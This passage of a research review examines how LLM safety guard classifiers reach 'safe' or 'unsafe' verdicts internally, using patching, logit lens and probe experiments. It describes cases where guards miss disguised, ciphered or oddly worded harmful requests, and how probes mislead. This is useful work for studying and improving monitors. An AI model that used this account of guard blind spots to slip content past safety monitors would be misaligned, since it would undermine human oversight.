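In Gemma, the verdict was readable five or six layers before the handoff. This may be because the final token's vector already partly encodes a verdict at layer 20, but later layers keep adding information from the original input, which can override a patched vector. The two thresholds also aren't equivalent, since AUC can exceed 0.9 when the scores differ only slightly but consistently, while recovery has to cover half the distance between two probabilities. The samples were different too, because the patching excluded misclassified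 pairs.

Comparing the models also points to a similar depth. For each model and layer, the team recorded which edits changed the final token's vector in similar ways, then measured how well these patterns matched across models. On image pairs, the match rose well above that of randomly shuffled pairs from about layer 40 in Qwen, 15 to 17 in InternVL3 and 23 in Gemma. On text pairs, the models also matched in early layers, perhaps because they respond to the same word changes in similar ways, so a match alone isn't evidence that a verdict has formed.

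### What the experiment can't establish

None of the three models is a trained guard model. Fine-tuning on thousands of one-word verdicts could move the handoff earlier or later, so the handoff layers above shouldn't be assumed to hold for Llama Guard or ShieldGemma. The samples are also small, with as few as 15 pairs for a result. The text and image experiments used different instructions and pictures, so a one-layer difference between them is weak evidence about how the models process words and images.

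The patching results also cover only pairs that the model classified correctly. Wrong verdicts, which may matter most to an operator, could form at a different layer or depend on other token positions.

A successful patch shows that the inserted vector is sufficient to change the verdict in that run. Showing that it is necessary would require removing the relevant information from the vector and finding that the model can't reach the same verdict by another route. A patch can also fail because two positions each hold a copy of the evidence. Patching either one alone may then do nothing, although patching both would reverse the verdict. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) repeats a warning from earlier work that patching gives evidence of a causal contribution in a particular setup and doesn't fully explain a model's algorithm.

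### Text-only models and the logit lens

The handoff also occurs in text-only reasoning models. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) patched such models at a word in their reasoning that determined the final answer. The effect of patching that word faded in later layers. At about the same depth, patching the last tokens before the answer began to have an effect.

Mukherjee and Sitaram compared patching with the logit lens in language models that judge which of two answers is better. In the median judge, patching first reliably flipped the verdict 58% of the way through the network, while the lens first matched the verdict at 91%. The patching layer was earlier in 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements. The settling layer can't be earlier than the lens's first match, so it would lag behind patching by at least as much.

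Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues fitted a direction at each layer and found the verdict at or before the handoff. The apparent conflict with this result may be because the logit lens can miss information that isn't yet in its final form. The depths for the judges are approximate, because the patches covered only ten depths and a small sample of pairs per judge. When the judges scored a single answer against a rubric, patching took effect much later, at 90 to 100% of the depth, so the handoff can depend on the task as well as the model.

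In the same study, Mukherjee and Sitaram tested direct logit attribution. They ranked the parts of each network by their contributions to the final logits and again by how much the verdict changed when they disabled each part. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.31. Attribution was highest around layer 30, but disabling a part changed the verdict most around layer 18. Attribution misses the effects that an early part has through later ones, and in the biases they traced, 82% of the effect was indirect.

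### Tests on trained text guards

No published study appears to have used matched pairs to measure a handoff layer in a trained text guard. The nearest result is in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (2026), where patching the final position of the 26-layer guard Shieldstral flipped at least 99% of verdicts at every layer from 20 onwards. According to the paper, this shows only that the verdict is read out there.

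Other interventions on guards have changed the verdict without locating a handoff. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, wrote harmful requests in an indirect and a blunt version and averaged the difference between the guard's internal vectors for the two. Karne then added this direction to eight middle layers of Qwen3Guard while it judged other requests in their indirect version:

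| Share of the average difference added | Requests flagged | Requests flagged, random direction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 26% |
| One fifth | 57% | 28% |
| One half | 91% | 28% |
| All | 100% | 26% |

The random directions were equally long, so the disturbance alone doesn't explain the effect on the guard. A direction computed from blunt and indirect versions of harmless requests raised the rate to 70% at half strength, which suggests that wording affects the verdict separately from harm. Because Karne changed all eight layers at once, the result doesn't show which of them matter.

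In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) hid harmful passages in long harmless texts and found the 5% of attention heads that most consistently attended to those passages. Most of these heads were between 40 and 70% of the way through the six guards. Multiplying these heads' attention to the harmful passage by 8 raised recall by an average of 6.4 points, while doing the same to random heads lowered it slightly. More attention from these heads is therefore enough to produce some additional "unsafe" verdicts.

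Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, came closer to testing necessity. They set the output of each attention head to zero in turn and measured how much performance fell, both in Llama Guard 2 and in smaller toxicity classifiers built on two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa. In the smaller classifiers, zeroing the most important head lowered accuracy by 5 and 12 points on Wikipedia comments, but by only about half a point on machine-generated statements about minority groups. This small drop suggests that no single head is essential for that task, or that other heads can compensate. Zeroing can also exaggerate a head's importance, because it gives later layers inputs unlike those in training.

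*ConsisGuard* (2026) traced heads in guards that write a rationale before their verdict, and found that the location of the heads with the largest effects varies with model size and architecture. A handoff layer measured in one guard may therefore be wrong for another, even if both use the same labels.

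## Signs of harmful content in layers before the verdict

An intermediate layer can contain evidence that a message is harmful without containing a decision to output "unsafe". Evidence is anything in the residual stream that distinguishes harmful messages from harmless ones. The decision is the part of the residual stream that raises the "unsafe" logit above the "safe" logit. The fitted direction in the vision-language models mostly tracked the decision, whether or not the decision was correct.

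When a guard wrongly answers "safe", it may have failed to recover the harmful meaning, or it may have recovered it but not turned it into an "unsafe" verdict in the later layers. D is negative in both cases. Zhang and colleagues tried to tell the two apart in *Unread or Unenforced?* and point out that they need different remedies. More training on verdicts might fix the second problem, but a better decision rule wouldn't fix the first, because the guard hasn't recovered the meaning the rule would need.

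### Why a probe can succeed where D shows nothing

D measures the residual stream only along the label direction, r, but a fitted probe can use any direction. In Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model whose residual stream has 2,560 dimensions, two random directions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.02, so evidence of harm could easily lie in a direction that has little effect on D.

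The invented numbers below are the positions of three messages along r and along a second direction, e, which is perpendicular to r and carries evidence of harm.

| Message | Layer 20, along r | Layer 20, along e | Last layer, along r | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 0.1 | 3.0 | 4.0 | unsafe |
| Disguised harmful request | 0.1 | 2.5 | −1.0 | safe |
| Harmless request | 0.1 | 0.2 | −3.0 | safe |

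At layer 20, the logit lens gives all three messages a D close to zero, while a probe along e separates the two harmful requests from the harmless one. Later layers normally convert a high value along e into a high value along r. They fail to do this for the disguised request, and the guard answers "safe" even though a probe at layer 20 would have flagged it.

The probe can mislead because fitting finds whatever direction separates the harmful examples from the safe ones. If the harmful examples happen to be longer, that direction may encode length.

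### Layer sweeps in general-purpose models

Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety From Within*, fitted a probe at each layer of Qwen3-4B to classify records of AI agents using tools. Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes, peaked at 80.9 at layer 22 of 36 and was 79.0 at the last layer. The 1.9-point gap is no larger than the margin of error on the layer-22 probe's test score, and picking the best of 36 layers slightly inflates the peak.

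So nearly everything that a linear probe can find at layer 22 is still available at the last layer. If a guard with similar layers showed no trace of this evidence in D, the evidence would probably still be there, but in a direction other than r. But Qwen3-4B isn't a guard, and training it to output one of two labels could change its last layers considerably.

*LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents SIREN, a detector that uses the same model's layers to detect harmful content in ordinary prompts and replies. Its single-layer probes, which use the average vector over all tokens, reached a macro-F1 of about 79 in the middle layers, again higher than at the last layer. Combining selected vector entries from every layer raised SIREN's score to 86.7, compared with 83.4 on the same benchmarks for Qwen3Guard-4B, a guard built from the same base model.

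Some of SIREN's 3.3-point lead over Qwen3Guard may come from learning each benchmark's policy, because SIREN had trained on examples from all seven benchmarks, while Qwen3Guard ran as released. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.697 for SIREN and 0.749 for the smallest Llama Guard 3 on regulatory compliance cases, which are unlike SIREN's training data. Jiao and colleagues also did not probe the inside of any guard, so their layer results only suggest where to look in one.

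In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) report that the signal of harmfulness rises steadily through the layers instead of peaking in the middle. They fitted a harm direction at each layer of four general-purpose models and measured its cosine similarity with the last token's vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine for harmful prompts was near zero up to about layer 8 and around 0.4 or more by the end, while the cosine for harmless prompts showed no consistent rise.

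The two patterns are compatible, since a higher average doesn't guarantee better separation. Suppose harmful prompts average 0.2 at a middle layer and 0.4 at the last, while harmless ones average 0 at both. If the standard deviation within each group grows from 0.05 to 0.2, the groups are four standard deviations apart at the middle layer but only two at the last. So we can't tell from a rising curve which layer best separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.

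Probes don't generally beat a guard's output either. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) compared four probes inside a 32-billion-parameter chat model with separate monitors that were given only the text. On complete replies, the best probe had an AUC of 0.982, compared with 0.996 for the streaming version of Qwen3Guard. A probe can add little when a guard's output already separates messages this well.

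### Evidence inside guards that is missing from D

Another experiment by Jiao and Anderson provides the clearest case, for trained guards, of evidence that D doesn't reflect. They used 180 pairs of agent records. Within each pair, the messages and the final action are identical, and only the description of the tool that the agent calls is different. In one pair, the agent logs in to a user's Twitter account. The safe version of the tool has inputs named "username" and "password", each with a description. In the unsafe version, the inputs are named "u" and "p", and nothing indicates which one takes the password.

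For each pair, Jiao and Anderson checked whether the unsafe record had the higher D, which would happen half the time by chance. In all three guards they tested, D did no better than chance. They then estimated a direction at each layer of the guards from the average difference between unsafe and safe records. On pairs left out of the estimate, this direction ranked up to 94% correctly. On 258 other pairs, where the agent's own output was harmful in one record and safe in the other, D alone ranked over 70% correctly.

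To check whether the direction had simply detected a damaged tool description, they made the same edit to a tool that the agent never called. In Qwen3-4B, the direction ranked the unsafe record above the original in 98% of pairs, but ranked the record with the harmless edit above the original in only 54%.

They also compared the fitted directions with the guards' label rows. At the last layer, the direction for harmful content was much closer to r than a random direction, but the direction for unsafe tool use was about as far from r as a random one. The tool-use result fits the invented example above, where the evidence is perpendicular to the direction that D measures.

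It is less clear that the guards represented the tool use as harmful. The direction may encode that the called tool has unclear inputs without encoding that this is unsafe. The "unsafe" label comes from the benchmark's design, and nobody reran the agents to see whether the edit caused a leak. Content guards also have policies on what people and assistants write, so their developers may have intended D to be unaffected by vague input names.

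A guard that almost always answers "safe" can still have useful information in its label score. The full benchmark that supplied the tool pairs also includes ten other kinds of attack. On that benchmark, Qwen3Guard's normal verdicts had a macro-F1 of 34.7, about what a classifier would get by calling everything safe. A new cut-off for its unsafe score, chosen on separate examples, raised this to 64.9. A researcher should therefore check how well D ranks the missed messages before using a probe to look for hidden evidence.

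### From plain text to altered text

Zhang and colleagues looked for hidden evidence in Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. They took 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics, and applied 19 reversible alterations to each, from superficial changes in the characters to full ciphers. The experiment works as follows:

1. Fit a probe on the guard's internal vectors to separate harmful requests from harmless ones in plain text.
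2. Run the guard on the altered requests and apply the same probe without refitting it.
3. In the same forward pass, compare the two label logits at the verdict position.

Refitting the probe on altered text would be circular, because a new probe could tell the two altered sets apart by any difference between them, whether or not the guard had recovered the meaning. The team tried all 32 layers and two token positions, and kept the layer and position with the highest AUC.

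They then tested whether that AUC was better than chance. The standard method shuffles the "harmful" and "harmless" labels many times and checks whether the real AUC exceeds the shuffled ones. By this test, the AUC was better than chance for 17 of the 19 alterations with Llama Guard 3 and for 12 with WildGuard. Most of these results did not hold after three further controls. Without those controls, the results would have meant that both guards recover harmful content from many ciphers and let almost all of it through.

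- The harmful requests averaged 86 characters and the harmless ones 74, so sorting by length alone gives an AUC of 0.654, and the alterations preserve the difference. Shuffling labels only among requests of similar length takes this advantage away.
- For 12 alterations, Llama Guard 3's base model couldn't restore the text of a single request, and for WildGuard's base model the number was 14. Whatever a probe detects there is presumably not the content. Its AUC on these alterations sets a floor, two standard deviations above their average, which the others must exceed.
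- An altered request is still one of the 200 requests on which the team fitted the probe, so the probe might recognise the request itself. The team refitted it on half of the requests and tested it on altered versions of the other half, averaging over 200 random splits. The highest AUC fell from 0.985 to 0.845.

| Controls so far | Llama Guard 3, alterations accepted | WildGuard, alterations accepted |
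|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 17 | 12 |
| Plus similar length | 6 | 7 |
| Plus floor | 4 | 4 |
| Plus unseen requests | 3 | 4 |

The floor eliminated the most striking result of the first analysis. Under one cipher, the probe had marked 77% of harmful requests as readable inside Llama Guard 3, which blocked none of them. That cipher was one of the 12 alterations that the base model couldn't reverse at all.

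An alteration that fails a control doesn't show that the guard missed the content, because another kind of probe, or one at a different position, might still find it. Zhang and colleagues therefore classify those cases as unmeasured. Neither guard blocked more than 2 of 100 harmful requests under any cipher, and the experiment can't show whether the guards recovered the content.

The verdicts also needed a control because a short sentence before each altered request named the alteration, and a guard might block a request because of that sentence alone. Under one of the four alterations remaining for WildGuard, it blocked 25 of 100 harmful requests, but it blocked 44 of 100 harmless plain texts preceded by the same sentence. Zhang and colleagues dropped this alteration because they couldn't treat WildGuard's blocks as responses to harm.

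### What 8 and 7 requests per 100 can show

The result held for both guards under one superficial change to the characters. Out of every 100 harmful requests, the probe identified as harmful an average of 8.1 that Llama Guard 3 labeled "safe" and 6.8 that WildGuard labeled "safe". Without the control for unseen requests, the counts were 17 and 23.

In these counts, Zhang and colleagues treat a request as "readable" when its probe score is higher than 75% of the scores of harmless requests under the same alteration. By this definition, about a quarter of the harmless requests are also readable.

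Llama Guard 3 missed 17 of the 100 harmful requests, and WildGuard missed 29. If the probe couldn't distinguish these missed requests from harmless ones, it would still mark a quarter of them as readable, giving a baseline of 4.3 per 100 harmful requests for Llama Guard 3 and 7.3 for WildGuard. WildGuard's count of 6.8 is no higher than its baseline. Llama Guard 3's count of 8.1 is about twice its baseline, but it ranged from 2 to 16 across nearly all of the random splits.

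Zhang and colleagues treat both counts as lower bounds, since a probe will miss some harmful requests that it wasn't trained on. But false alarms inflate the counts, and for WildGuard they could account for the whole result. Over the full set of requests, the probe found evidence of harm with an AUC of about 0.77 in both guards. It is much less certain that this evidence was present in the requests that got a negative D.

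### Probes that recognise phrasing

Probes can also mislead on plain text. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, fitted probes to the last layer of several general-purpose models, using harmful prompts from safety benchmarks and harmless ones from general instruction or question sets. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new examples from the same datasets. But a probe on Llama 3.1 8B whose harmful training prompts came from one benchmark detected only 29% of the harmful prompts in another.

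A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, usually exceeded 95% accuracy when the training and test examples came from the same datasets. A probe's accuracy on such a test therefore can't show that it detects anything beyond vocabulary.

Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each prompt and keep the rest, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The Llama probe still classified about 79% of these harmless prompts as harmful. After GPT-4o reworded the same prompts, the figure fell to 2–4%, because the probe had mostly learned the benchmarks' phrasing.

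The harmless examples probably contributed to this, because they differed from the harmful ones in style as well as content. Topic-matched requests, like those in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, make the shortcut harder to use. The results don't rule out that the models have a better representation of harm, because a probe can be accurate without using it.

Outperforming random directions doesn't show that a probe detects more than word choice. Sadhu and colleagues fitted a single direction on ten datasets and tested it on an eleventh, repeating this for each dataset. The average AUC was 0.728, compared with 0.557 for random directions, but a model that used only word frequencies also averaged 0.728.

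### Claiming that a guard recognised harm and answered "safe"

Before making this claim about a message, a researcher needs a reliable verdict. The label mass must be close to 1, and D must be far enough below zero that neither rounding nor a small change in the cut-off would reverse the verdict.

The evidence has to come from inside the guard and from messages not used to fit the probe. The probe should predict harm better than length and word counts do, and it should flag harmful messages the guard missed more often than harmless messages in the same format. Pairs that differ only in the harmful detail are the strongest test, especially with a control like Jiao and Anderson's edit to an unused tool. The harm must fall under the guard's policy, because otherwise "safe" may be the correct answer.

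Meeting these conditions would show that the harm was readable, but the guard's verdict may not depend on what the probe reads. Sadhu and colleagues found an example in Latent Policy Guard, which takes written rules as part of its input. The guard gave the correct position of the relevant clause at least 91% of the time, but its verdict barely changed when they replaced that clause with a permissive one.

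Zhang and colleagues propose removing the probe's direction from the guard's residual stream and checking whether the verdict changes, but they haven't yet run this test. It would be most informative on harmful messages that the guard blocks, because the messages it misses already have a negative D. If removing the direction changed the verdict on blocked messages from "unsafe" to "safe", and removing random directions didn't, that would show that the guard's verdict normally depends on the evidence the probe detects.

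The researcher could then compare how far blocked and missed messages lie along the direction. If they lie equally far along it, the missed messages contained the usual evidence, and something in the later layers kept it from raising D. If the missed messages lie less far along it, the evidence was already weaker before the later layers, which may explain the negative D.
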